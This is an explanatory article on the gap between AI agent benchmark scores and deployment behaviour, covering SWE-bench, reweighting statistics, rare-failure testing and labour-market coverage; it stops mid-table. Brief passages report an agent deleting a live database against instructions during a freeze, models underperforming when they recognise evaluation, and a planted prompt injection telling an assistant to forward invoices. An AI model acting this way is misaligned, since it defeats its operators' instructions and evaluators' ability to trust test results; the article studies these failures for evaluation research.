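# Do benchmarks for AI agents represent real deployment? The representativeness gap in evaluation

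## What benchmark scores for agents are taken to show

An AI agent consists of a language model and its prompts, tools and safeguards, and it acts through those tools over many steps. Agents repair software, search the web, make purchases and handle customer service, with much less human oversight than a chatbot gets. Developers and buyers compare agents largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completes.

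An agent's benchmark score can be read narrowly, as showing that it solved more of these particular tasks than another agent, or broadly, as a forecast of how it will behave when a hospital or a software firm uses it. Only the broad reading assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the situations the agent will meet in use, both in kind and in how often each kind occurs. Critics of current practice doubt that they do, and describe a representativeness gap between what a benchmark measures and what deployment would show.

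Some safety decisions already rely on the broad reading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Two developers, xAI and Magic, tied their risk thresholds to benchmark scores. At Magic, crossing a threshold leads to further tests and protective measures, or to a halt in development. If the score understates or overstates what the system does outside the test, these steps come too late or are taken unnecessarily.

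### How a benchmark turns work into a score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a prominent coding benchmark, for example, draws its tasks from GitHub, where programmers store code, report problems ("issues") and submit changes ("pull requests"). Each task consists of the text of a real issue and a snapshot of the repository (the project's complete code) from before the fix. The system must edit the code to fix the problem, without seeing the tests that will score its edit.

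One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had complained that a Sphinx extension misformatted the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave the issue and the full text of the code that needed repair to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained to fix such issues. The model found the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on, so it failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off. It therefore failed the task, because SWE-bench counts a task as resolved only if every associated test passes. Each task has at least one test that failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 further tests that check whether the edit broke anything else.

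SWE-Llama answered in one go, while an agent works in a loop of opening files, running code, reading error messages and trying again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out each step and sets the limits. The setup around a model can affect its score a good deal, even without a loop. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the same model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the benchmark's tasks when a search program chose the files for it, 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, and 5.9% when it received only the lines around the edits in those files.

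Jimenez and colleagues drew the SWE-bench tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects, which they chose for their popularity because popular projects tend to be better maintained and tested. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. Then they dropped any that would not install and run, and any without a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), some of these still had overly specific tests or vague issue descriptions, and OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a revised set, SWE-bench Verified, to address these faults.

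Some evaluators report a 50% time horizon instead of a percentage score. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the 50% horizon for leading systems on software tasks was just over two hours, while the horizon for an 80% success rate was 25 minutes.

### The argument against reading scores as forecasts

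Jimenez and colleagues called SWE-bench "a faithful mirror of real world coding environments". Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Benchmark Islands* that a good score on such a test does not establish how an agent will behave in deployment.

1. An agent is trustworthy to the degree that it has five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social-ethical alignment and operational integrity.
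2. How far an agent shows each property depends on the scenario, that is, on the task, the tools, the people, the constraints and the stakes.
3. The scenarios that agents meet in deployment are varied and heavy-tailed, so that rare, extreme cases carry a large part of the total harm.
4. Benchmarks sample these scenarios narrowly and mostly leave out the rare and costly ones.
5. Therefore a high benchmark score can give false confidence about deployment.

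An assistant that runs a small firm's email and calendar can illustrate the five properties. It is reliable if it books the right train every week, not just most weeks. It is robust if it resists prompt injection, such as a line planted in an incoming message that tells it to forward all invoices to a stranger. It is safe if it refuses to send the payroll file outside the firm, even when an employee asks. It has social-ethical alignment if, for instance, an applicant's surname doesn't affect how it ranks job applications. It has operational integrity if, when the calendar service stops responding, it reports the failure instead of claiming to have booked the meeting.

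Qi and colleagues grant that each benchmark gives a useful signal about the behaviour it tests, but they argue that the separate results do not combine into a measure of behaviour in deployment. One benchmark tests coding and another tests resistance to planted instructions, while a working agent may encounter a planted instruction in the middle of a coding job, with a slow connection and an impatient user. An agent that handles each of these pressures separately may still fail when they occur together. Qi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to design the mix of scenarios before adding more tests. They define trustworthiness as the average of measured behaviour over all deployment scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs.

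### What would count against each premise

The list of five properties is a definition, so no experiment can refute it, but there are competing definitions. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found trustworthiness to be a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. They cite an earlier list of five elements that includes transparency, which Qi and colleagues leave out, and note that some scholars locate trustworthiness in the perceptions of the person who trusts. The dispute has little effect on the argument, because the remaining premises apply unchanged to any list whose items describe how an agent behaves. They would not apply to whether the developer publishes its documentation, for example, because that is the same in every scenario.

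The premise that an agent's behaviour depends on the scenario is an empirical claim, and a fairly safe one. Bengio and colleagues collect several examples. Irrelevant information in a maths problem can significantly lower a model's accuracy, and a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent's whole task on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia, so a quiz with mostly American questions would make them look better than an Ethiopian user would find them. An agent whose success rate stayed level as tasks, users and tools changed would count against the premise, and almost any test set would do for such an agent. The argument also needs a further condition, because variation between scenarios distorts a forecast only if the scenarios in which the agent does badly are more or less common in deployment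 than in the test.

The heavy tail is the least secure of the empirical premises, because Qi and colleagues assert it without data on its shape. They cite a case in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, with records of more than a thousand users, during an explicit freeze on changes and against instructions to wait for human approval. This shows that severe failures happen, but one case can't establish what share of all harm from agents comes from failures of that size, as a heavy tail claim requires. The phrase can also mean either that deployment contains many unusual kinds of request, each rare and most of them harmless, or that a few rare events do more harm than everything else combined. If only the first is true, a larger and more varied test set would be enough. The second is the one that matters for safety, and incident records showing that most damage came from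 common, modest errors would be evidence against it.

One can settle whether benchmarks sample narrowly by counting. Qi and colleagues made a start by auditing six benchmarks, including SWE-bench. For each benchmark, they rated eight dimensions as a primary target, a partial target or hardly covered. None of the six had operational constraints, social context or the severity of consequences as a primary target, and all six hardly covered social context. But the ratings are the team's own qualitative judgements, and the choice of benchmarks favours their case. The paper names six other suites that extend coverage to office software, computer use, general assistance and planted instructions, but the audit table in the March version omits all six. A benchmark whose mix of tasks matched the records of real use would be a counterexample to the claim that benchmarks sample narrowly. So would a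 set of benchmarks that together covered the missing dimensions and also tested pressures in combination.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is limited in two ways. First, a narrow sample can understate performance as well as overstate it. A test made up of unusually hard tasks, for example, would understate how well an agent does on ordinary ones. False confidence is the more dangerous error, and Qi and colleagues focus on it, but the premises about sampling don't by themselves show that it is the more common one. Second, the conclusion is about how well an agent performs in absolute terms, not how it ranks against others. Two agents could both fall well short of their scores in deployment and still keep their rank order, so a buyer who only wants the better one could still use the scores to choose it.

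### Three parts of the gap

Writers use "gap" for different kinds of mismatch between benchmarks and deployment. SWE-bench has all of them, and it is useful to distinguish them because fixing one may leave the others unchanged.

Task mix is the share of each kind of task in a benchmark or in deployment. Every SWE-bench task is a change to one of 12 popular Python projects, and each had a human fix that came with tests. A firm with an old payroll system in another language, few tests and a backlog of vague requests has a different mix. An evaluator can correct the average score for this by weighting each kind of task by its share in deployment, but only if the benchmark includes some tasks of every kind the firm cares about.

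Operating conditions are everything around the task, such as the wording of the request, the user's behaviour, tool faults, the state left by earlier work, and time limits. A SWE-bench issue averages 195 words, often with code to reproduce the fault, and nobody else changes the repository while the system works. In deployment, the same bug can reach an agent as a one-line complaint from a user who changes their mind halfway through. Even if a benchmark's mix of tasks matched deployment exactly, its score could still misrepresent how well the agent performs there. The remedy is to vary the conditions in the test and measure how much the results change.

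The success criterion is the rule by which an outcome counts as good. In SWE-bench, the rule is that the code must pass the tests. Jimenez and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because they found that code from models was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human solutions. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. An automatic grader, a program that scores results without human judgement, would have passed that code, but a maintainer responsible for it afterwards might well have rejected it.

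Qi and colleagues focus mainly on task mix and operating conditions, both part of what they call the scenario. They argue that the choice of metric is no longer the only bottleneck in evaluation, and they emphasize the distribution of scenarios. The criterion for success deserves more attention than they give it, because if it is faulty, even a perfectly representative sample yields a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

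### How the worry became official

Doubts about what benchmarks show predate AI agents. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised the common practice in AI research of treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards general ability. They described this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. Qi and colleagues make the more practical point that a benchmark may measure coding quite well and still be a poor guide to performance in a particular workplace. They cite *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review by Maria Eriksson and colleagues, to support the claim that scores are unreliable when benchmark scenarios don't match real use.

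In the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility ...". They list it among the main technical obstacles to managing AI risk. World leaders mandated the report at a summit in 2023, and over 100 experts contributed to this edition, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. An independent team wrote the text and the nominees gave only technical feedback, so it does not commit any government to its findings. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that the gap exists and needs closing soon.

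Elsewhere in the same work, Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that tests often overstate how useful AI systems are in practice. The two claims need different evidence, because scores that were always too high by the same amount would predict real performance very well once someone had measured the difference. They cite one study that bears on prediction, in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more dependable models. A second study found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had done well on benchmarks. This shows that good scores had not ruled out the failures, but without the rate of such answers,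 it shows little about how common they were.

They also point out that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, a difficulty that the argument from scenarios leaves out. In some experiments, models have underperformed during evaluation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one of the operating conditions, but it is hard to control. An evaluator could copy a workplace's tasks, users and tools exactly and still get a misleading score if the agent recognised that it was being tested.

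## The statistics of estimating deployment behaviour from a test set

Qi and colleagues define an agent's trustworthiness as an average over the scenarios it meets in deployment, which makes the dispute about benchmarks a sampling problem. Nobody can run an agent through every scenario, so an evaluator must estimate the average from the scenarios in a test set. Statisticians and safety engineers studied this kind of estimate long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned applies here.

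### The average and its estimate

Let s stand for a scenario and m(a, s) for how well agent a behaves in it. The deployment average is

T(a) = E[m(a, s)], where s follows the deployment distribution.

E stands for the expected value, which is the average result across scenarios, weighted by each scenario's share of deployment. For Qi and colleagues, m(a, s) is a list of five scores, one for each of their properties, so T(a) is a list of five averages. The arithmetic is the same for each, and the examples here use a single score, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. In the examples, T(a) is therefore the agent's success rate in deployment.

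An evaluator with a test set Q estimates T(a) by a weighted average over its tasks:

T̂(a) = Σ w(s) m(a, s) / Σ w(s), with both sums over the tasks in Q.

An ordinary benchmark score gives every task the same weight. Equal weights are correct if the tasks are a random sample of deployment tasks. If the benchmark has too many tasks of one kind and too few of another, each task's weight should be the deployment share of its kind divided by the benchmark share of that kind.

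Software engineers have long used the same formula for conventional programs. They call the deployment distribution an operational profile, a concept developed by the reliability engineer John Musa. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to language models. In the formula's simplest form, the probability that a program fails on its next input is the total share of the operational profile made up of inputs on which it fails. Two people who run the same program can therefore experience different failure rates if one of them enters fault-triggering inputs more often than the other.

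Counting faults is therefore a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao therefore distinguishes testing to find faults, which favours difficult and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates use to estimate how often the system will fail. Many benchmarks are closer to fault-finding tests, because their tasks were chosen for being hard.

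Even a correctly weighted benchmark score can refer to different averages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of test items, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all potential items similar to those. Suppose an agent completes 86 of 100 tasks. An evaluator can measure its benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by running it on the same tasks repeatedly. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the possible similar tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 79% to 93%. More runs on the same tasks can narrow this interval somewhat, but they can't remove the uncertainty about untested tasks.

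The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also affects comparisons between models. Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three popular question-answering benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the guidance, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither figure is the deployment average, because even generalized accuracy refers to items like those in the benchmark.

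The interval of 79% to 93% also assumes that the tasks are independent draws, which they often aren't. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench has a fixed mix of code repositories, and that tasks from the same codebase may share features that raise or lower every model's results on all of them. An evaluator therefore learns less about how a model will do on a new project from a hundred tasks drawn from a dozen projects than from a hundred tasks drawn from a hundred projects.

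### A suite with the wrong mix

Suppose a customer-service agent is tested on a suite of 100 tasks, mostly simple order queries, but handles many more refund disputes in deployment.

| Kind of request | Tasks in the suite | Success rate | Share of deployment | Weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 80 | 0.90 | 30% | 0.375 |
| Address changes | 15 | 0.80 | 30% | 2 |
| Refund disputes | 5 | 0.40 | 40% | 8 |

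The benchmark score is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.86. Weighted by the deployment shares, the average is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.67. A firm that expected the agent to fail on 14% of requests would find that it fails on 33%, although every success rate in the table is correct.

The wrong mix can also reverse the order of two agents. A rival with success rates of 0.85 on order queries, 0.80 on address changes and 0.60 on refund disputes would score 0.83 on the suite, three points behind, but it would succeed on 73.5% of requests in deployment, more than six points ahead. If both agents face the same mix, their order can reverse only when each is better than the other on at least one kind of request.

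### What reweighting costs

An evaluator who knows the deployment shares can correct the score without running new tasks, by weighting each task by its category's share of deployment divided by its share of the test set. Each refund dispute gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, each order query gets a weight of 0.30/0.80 = 0.375, and the weighted average is 0.67.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. A standard measure of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 391.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000/391.25, or about 26. The reweighted suite of 100 tasks estimates the deployment average about as precisely as 26 tasks drawn at random from deployment would. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, rises from just over 3 points to just over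 9.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the five refund disputes, of which the agent resolved two. If it had resolved one more, the benchmark score would have risen by one point and the reweighted score by eight. With two successes in five attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 5% to 85%. Even if the evaluator knew the other two success rates exactly, the deployment average could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.85.

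Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, ran into this limit with real agents. They took 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and compared a plain tool-using agent with versions that had extra steps, such as making a plan and checking the result. They used 40 tasks to pick the best version and to search for a mix of tasks on which its lead shrank, then used the other 40 to confirm the results. With one model, the version with a plan and a check led the plain agent by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks but tied with it on the other 40. After reweighting, the 40 confirmation tasks had an effective sample size of about 20, which Xu and colleagues considered too small to detect differences of practical size. They add that running the same tasks more times does not make up for a lack of new tasks.

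The deployment shares are also estimates. If 20 of the 50 requests in a firm's log are refund disputes, the true share of disputes could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. If the remaining requests are split evenly between order queries and address changes, the deployment average would lie between 0.60 and 0.73, before counting uncertainty about the success rates. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) keeps a range of possible shares, on the grounds that a short log rarely justifies confidence in a single estimate of usage.

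Often there is no deployment log. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that depends on an operational profile, but for lack of operational data its experiments use the sizes of benchmark datasets as a stand-in. This is enough to demonstrate the method, but it would be circular as a forecast, because a dataset's size reflects how many items its makers collected, and the purpose of reweighting is to remove that influence.

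Reweighting also assumes that each kind of task in the suite resembles the deployment requests of that kind. If all five refund disputes come from polite customers with a receipt, a weight of 8 magnifies any error that comes from their being untypical. Finer categories would reduce this problem but leave even fewer tasks in each.

### Scenarios that the suite lacks

Suppose the suite had contained no refund disputes. Their weight would be 0.40 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there would be no result to multiply by it. Order queries and address changes would contribute 0.51 to the deployment average, and refund disputes could add anything from 0 to 0.40, so the average could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.91. Testing more order queries would not narrow this range. The evaluator could drop disputes from the calculation and rescale the rest, which gives 0.85, but this assumes that the agent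 handles disputes as well as it handles everything else. Xu and colleagues state the same limit for their own method, which covers only "represented task types".

A usage log can at least be used to estimate how many future requests will be of kinds it doesn't contain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a rule that puts their share at roughly the share of logged requests whose kind occurs only once in the log. If 10 requests in a log of 200 are the only ones of their kind, about 5% of future requests will be of kinds not in the log. This gap is tolerable when estimating a success rate, because 5% of requests can change the average by at most 5 percentage points, but there is no such limit on the harm those requests can do.

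### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose an agent completes 300 runs without a serious failure, and the runs are independent draws from deployment. If the true probability of a serious failure is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/300, or 1%. With n clean runs the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For an agent that does 10,000 runs a day, 300 clean test runs therefore don't rule out a failure rate of 1%, or 100 serious failures a day.

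Evaluators of agents have begun to use this rule to plan how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, uses it to conclude that a claim of less than 1% damage needs a few hundred runs for each configuration, while weaker claims need fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes about 45 runs without a failure. The same calculation gives 77 runs if one fails and 105 if two do.

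For much rarer failures, a clean record is hardly evidence of safety. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of passing 300 runs cleanly, and an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 99.7% chance, so the test barely distinguishes them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which no harm-free result can be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline responses as harm makes the event more common and so easier to measure, but the evaluator then has to argue separately that borderline responses predict the serious ones.

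Aircraft software engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. Software that controls an aircraft may be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a test of one copy of such a system would have to run for over a million years before a failure could be expected. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

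*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths do occur and the aim is to estimate their rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars are no worse on those measures.

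Agents that work on separate office tasks are easier to test than aircraft or cars, because copies cost little and can run at the same time. Butler and Finelli describe a similar case, in which a system receives one input a day but testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. That system would need only 1.3 years of testing. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes three million runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, a thousand parallel copies would finish in three weeks. Finding three million scenarios that represent deployment, and judging the outcome of every one, is harder.

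A large number of test miles is worthless without representative scenarios. In a mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) noted that test miles support a comparison with human drivers only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions. A million miles on dry motorways would be little evidence of how a car handles icy side streets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a similar point about statistical certificates for agents, which hold only under assumptions about the model and the step from testing to deployment. Audits don't check those assumptions.

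### Severity and heavy tails

A count of failures doesn't measure their severity, and average harm is hard to estimate from a small test set when severe failures are rare. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's runs each cause 1,000 units of harm, for example by deleting a customer's records, and the other runs cause none. The average harm is 1 unit per run. A suite of 100 tasks has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of containing no harmful run, which gives an estimate of zero. About 9% of suites contain exactly one harmful run and give an estimate of 10 units, ten times too high. The estimates average to the right value over many suites, but no single suite can give a result near 1, and an evaluator usually has only one suite.

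This problem becomes worse if the losses are heavy-tailed in the formal sense, which means that the probability P(X > x) that a loss X exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Equivalently, eᵗˣ × P(X > x) is unbounded for every t > 0. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(X > x) = 1/xᵅ for x ≥ 1. The tail is heavier when α is smaller. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

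With α = 1.1, for example, the average loss is 11 units, and the largest 0.1% of losses account for 53% of the total. As before, about 90% of samples of 100 contain none of these largest losses, and those samples have an average loss of about 5 units, less than half the true value. Halving the typical error takes four times as many runs for ordinary data, but about 2,000 times as many for this distribution. In the earlier example, no loss exceeds 1,000 units, so its distribution isn't heavy-tailed in this sense, and a few hundred thousand runs would be enough to estimate the average loss quite well.

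A benchmark of a few hundred tasks is too small to show whether losses from agents have such a tail. A heavy tail would also affect only some of the quantities that evaluators report. A success rate can't be heavy-tailed, because each result is 0 or 1, so a rare kind of request can change the rate only slightly. A heavy tail matters when evaluators measure harm on a scale without a ceiling. Qi and colleagues emphasize rare events with high consequences, but in their own experiments they grade severity from 1 to 5. The worst violation therefore counts only as much as five of the mildest, and a few extreme events can't dominate the total in the way their argument describes.

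### Representative samples and risky ones

Qi and colleagues don't want a test set that merely copies deployment frequencies. They propose to divide the space of scenarios into regions, to estimate how often each region arises and how costly a failure there would be, and then to choose the test set Q that maximises

α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q).

Cov(Q) is higher if the set covers more of the regions, and Risk(Q) is higher if it includes more scenarios with serious consequences. Comp(Q) is higher if scenarios combine several pressures, such as a planted instruction during a tool fault. Red(Q) is a penalty for near-duplicate scenarios. The Greek letters are the weights on the terms. Qi and colleagues call this a design principle, not a fixed recipe. They don't define the four functions or give values for the weights, so two teams could follow the principle and build very different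 suites.

None of the four terms rewards matching the deployment mix, and the redundancy penalty works against it. In the earlier example, order queries make up 30% of requests. An evaluator needs many similar order queries to estimate the success rate on them precisely, but the penalty discourages every one after the first. Qi and colleagues acknowledge part of this conflict when they write that giving extra weight to high-consequence scenarios produces a risk-aware assessment and no longer a pure estimate of T(a).

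An evaluator can use importance sampling to test risky scenarios often without distorting the average, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. In this method, which Zhao describes as a way to combine fault-finding with reliability assessment, the evaluator over-samples the cases likely to fail, records by how much, and divides their results by that factor when computing the average.

Suppose risky scenarios make up 1% of deployment, and the agent fails in 20% of them and in 1% of ordinary scenarios. Each failure causes a loss of 1,000 units in a risky scenario and 1 unit in an ordinary one. The true failure rate is 1.19%, and the average loss is about 2 units per run. In a suite with 50 risky and 50 ordinary scenarios, the agent would fail about 10.5% of the time, nearly nine times the true rate. If the evaluator weights each risky run by 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 and each ordinary run by 0.99/0.50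 = 1.98, the estimate matches the true rate of 1.19%.

Over-sampling risky scenarios makes the estimate of harm much more precise. A random sample of 100 deployment scenarios would contain about one risky scenario, and the standard error of the average harm would be 4.5 units, more than twice the average itself. With the 50 risky scenarios and the correct weights, the standard error is 0.6 units. For the failure rate, however, the random sample is slightly better, with a standard error of 1.1 points against 1.4. The best suite therefore depends on which quantity is being estimated, and one that copies the deployment mix can be a poor choice for estimating harm.

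All of this depends on knowing the deployment frequencies. Qi and colleagues compared 13 systems on 100 synthetic scenarios that have severity grades but no frequencies, so nobody can convert the results into deployment rates. The median safety score, one minus the violation rate, was 0.23. The 22 safety scenarios included plausible pretexts for handing over confidential data, such as a claim that the legal department had asked for it. The score shows that most of the systems gave way to such pretexts in a simulated office. The share of real requests in which they would leak data could be far below 77%, or even below 1%, because it depends on how often anyone tries.

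*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests keeping the two purposes separate. One part of the evaluation uses tasks weighted by usage, and a separately reported module covers unusual and risky queries. Anyone who needs a single figure for deployment can combine the two results according to the estimated share of unusual queries. Buyers can see both results, and anyone with a different share can recombine them. This approach also works with deliberately unrepresentative tests, as tests for finding faults usually are.

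### A distribution that moves

The formula for T(a) assumes one fixed deployment distribution, but the distribution differs for each agent, group of users and date. The customer-service agent's success rate would be 0.83 instead of 0.67 at a shop whose requests are 70% order queries, 20% address changes and 10% refund disputes. Both figures are correct, so the agent has no single deployment performance. Zhao argues for this reason that a claim about reliability should specify the users, the conditions of use and the version of the system, and that changes in any of these may call for a new assessment.

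The distribution of requests also depends on the agent, because people give more difficult work to an agent that can handle it. Suppose the developer improves the customer-service agent so that it resolves 60% of refund disputes instead of 40%. With the old mix of requests, its overall success rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.75. But if the firm then sends it more disputes, so that they make up 80% of its work and the other two kinds of request 10% each, its success rate would be 0.65. The new version would have a lower success rate in deployment than the old one, even though it is better at disputes and no worse at anything else. Comparing success rates from two deployments can therefore mislead a buyer, just as a benchmark with the wrong mix can. A fair comparison would weight both agents' success rates on each kind of request by the same shares.

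In work with many steps, an agent's actions change the situations it faces later. An agent that files documents carelessly on Monday will face a disordered archive on Tuesday, which a more careful agent would not. A fixed list of tasks with a clean starting state leaves out the situations an agent creates for itself, and a log of another agent's work records the situations that other agent created.

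### When a gap appears, and in which direction

For a suite that contains every kind of deployment scenario, there is an exact expression for the error that comes from the task mix. Let w be the deployment share of a kind of task divided by its share in the benchmark, and m the agent's success rate on that kind. Then

deployment average − benchmark score = Cov(w, m),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, taken over the benchmark's tasks. If the agent does equally well on everything, or if its success is unrelated to which tasks the benchmark over-represents, the covariance is zero and the score is a good forecast in spite of the wrong mix. If the tasks that are missing or scarce in the benchmark are the ones on which the agent does badly, the covariance is negative and the score is too high. In the customer-service example it is −0.19.

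An agent can also succeed more often in deployment than on the test if the test's tasks are unusually hard. If the suite had contained 30 order queries, 30 address changes and 40 refund disputes, and the firm's requests had been 80% order queries, 15% address changes and 5% refund disputes, the same agent would have scored 67% on the suite and succeeded on 86% of requests in deployment.

Operating conditions and success criteria add another term, because an agent's success rate on the same kind of task may differ between the test and deployment. If vaguer requests lowered the success rate by 10 points on every kind of task, the customer-service agent's deployment average would fall from 0.67 to 0.57. If real users could answer the agent's questions and correct its mistakes, the rate might rise, and the two effects could cancel out. These calculations show how a gap can arise, but its size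 and direction depend on what real requests contain and how well agents handle the ones that benchmarks leave out.

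## Benchmark tasks compared with real work and real requests

To find out what benchmarks leave out, researchers have compared them with the US labour market, the logs of one organisation's agent and the requirements of public administration. All these comparisons showed large mismatches in content, but the apparent size of the mismatches depends on which record of real work the researchers used and how they categorised the tasks.

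### How benchmark makers choose their tasks

Few benchmark makers sample their tasks at random, whether from deployment or another source. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024, covering both agents and simpler uses. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks, and in 12.3%, all the tasks came from datasets that happened to be at hand.

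A benchmark maker who reuses a dataset also inherits choices made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Random sampling helps only if the maker samples from the right population. One benchmark of academic rewriting drew its passages at random from a search engine for research papers, which gives little evidence about the passages people would paste into a writing assistant.

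Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain language. About 41% used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. Fewer than a third of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which could reveal a gap between the two. The percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

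### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work people do for a living in the United States. It bases the comparison on O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and their tasks and activities, and uses it to classify work in two ways. The first classification has 23 job families, such as "Legal" or "Computer and Mathematical", which are divided into occupations and tasks. The second has 41 skills, such as getting information.

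Many large benchmarks consist of near-identical tasks, so Wang and colleagues added tasks from each in batches of five until further batches brought in hardly any new categories. This left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5, a language model, each task's instruction and the full classification, and asked it to list every kind of work and skill involved. It found a valid job family for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%.

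The paper gives two descriptions of the human check of these labels. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 random tasks, with agreement of about 90%. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of job families and 93% of skills. Many disputed cases were ambiguous, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or as programming. Errors of this size matter little for the largest categories but could easily double or halve the measured size of a very small one.

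Benchmark tasks turned out to be heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Other fields are also largely digital but hardly appear:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
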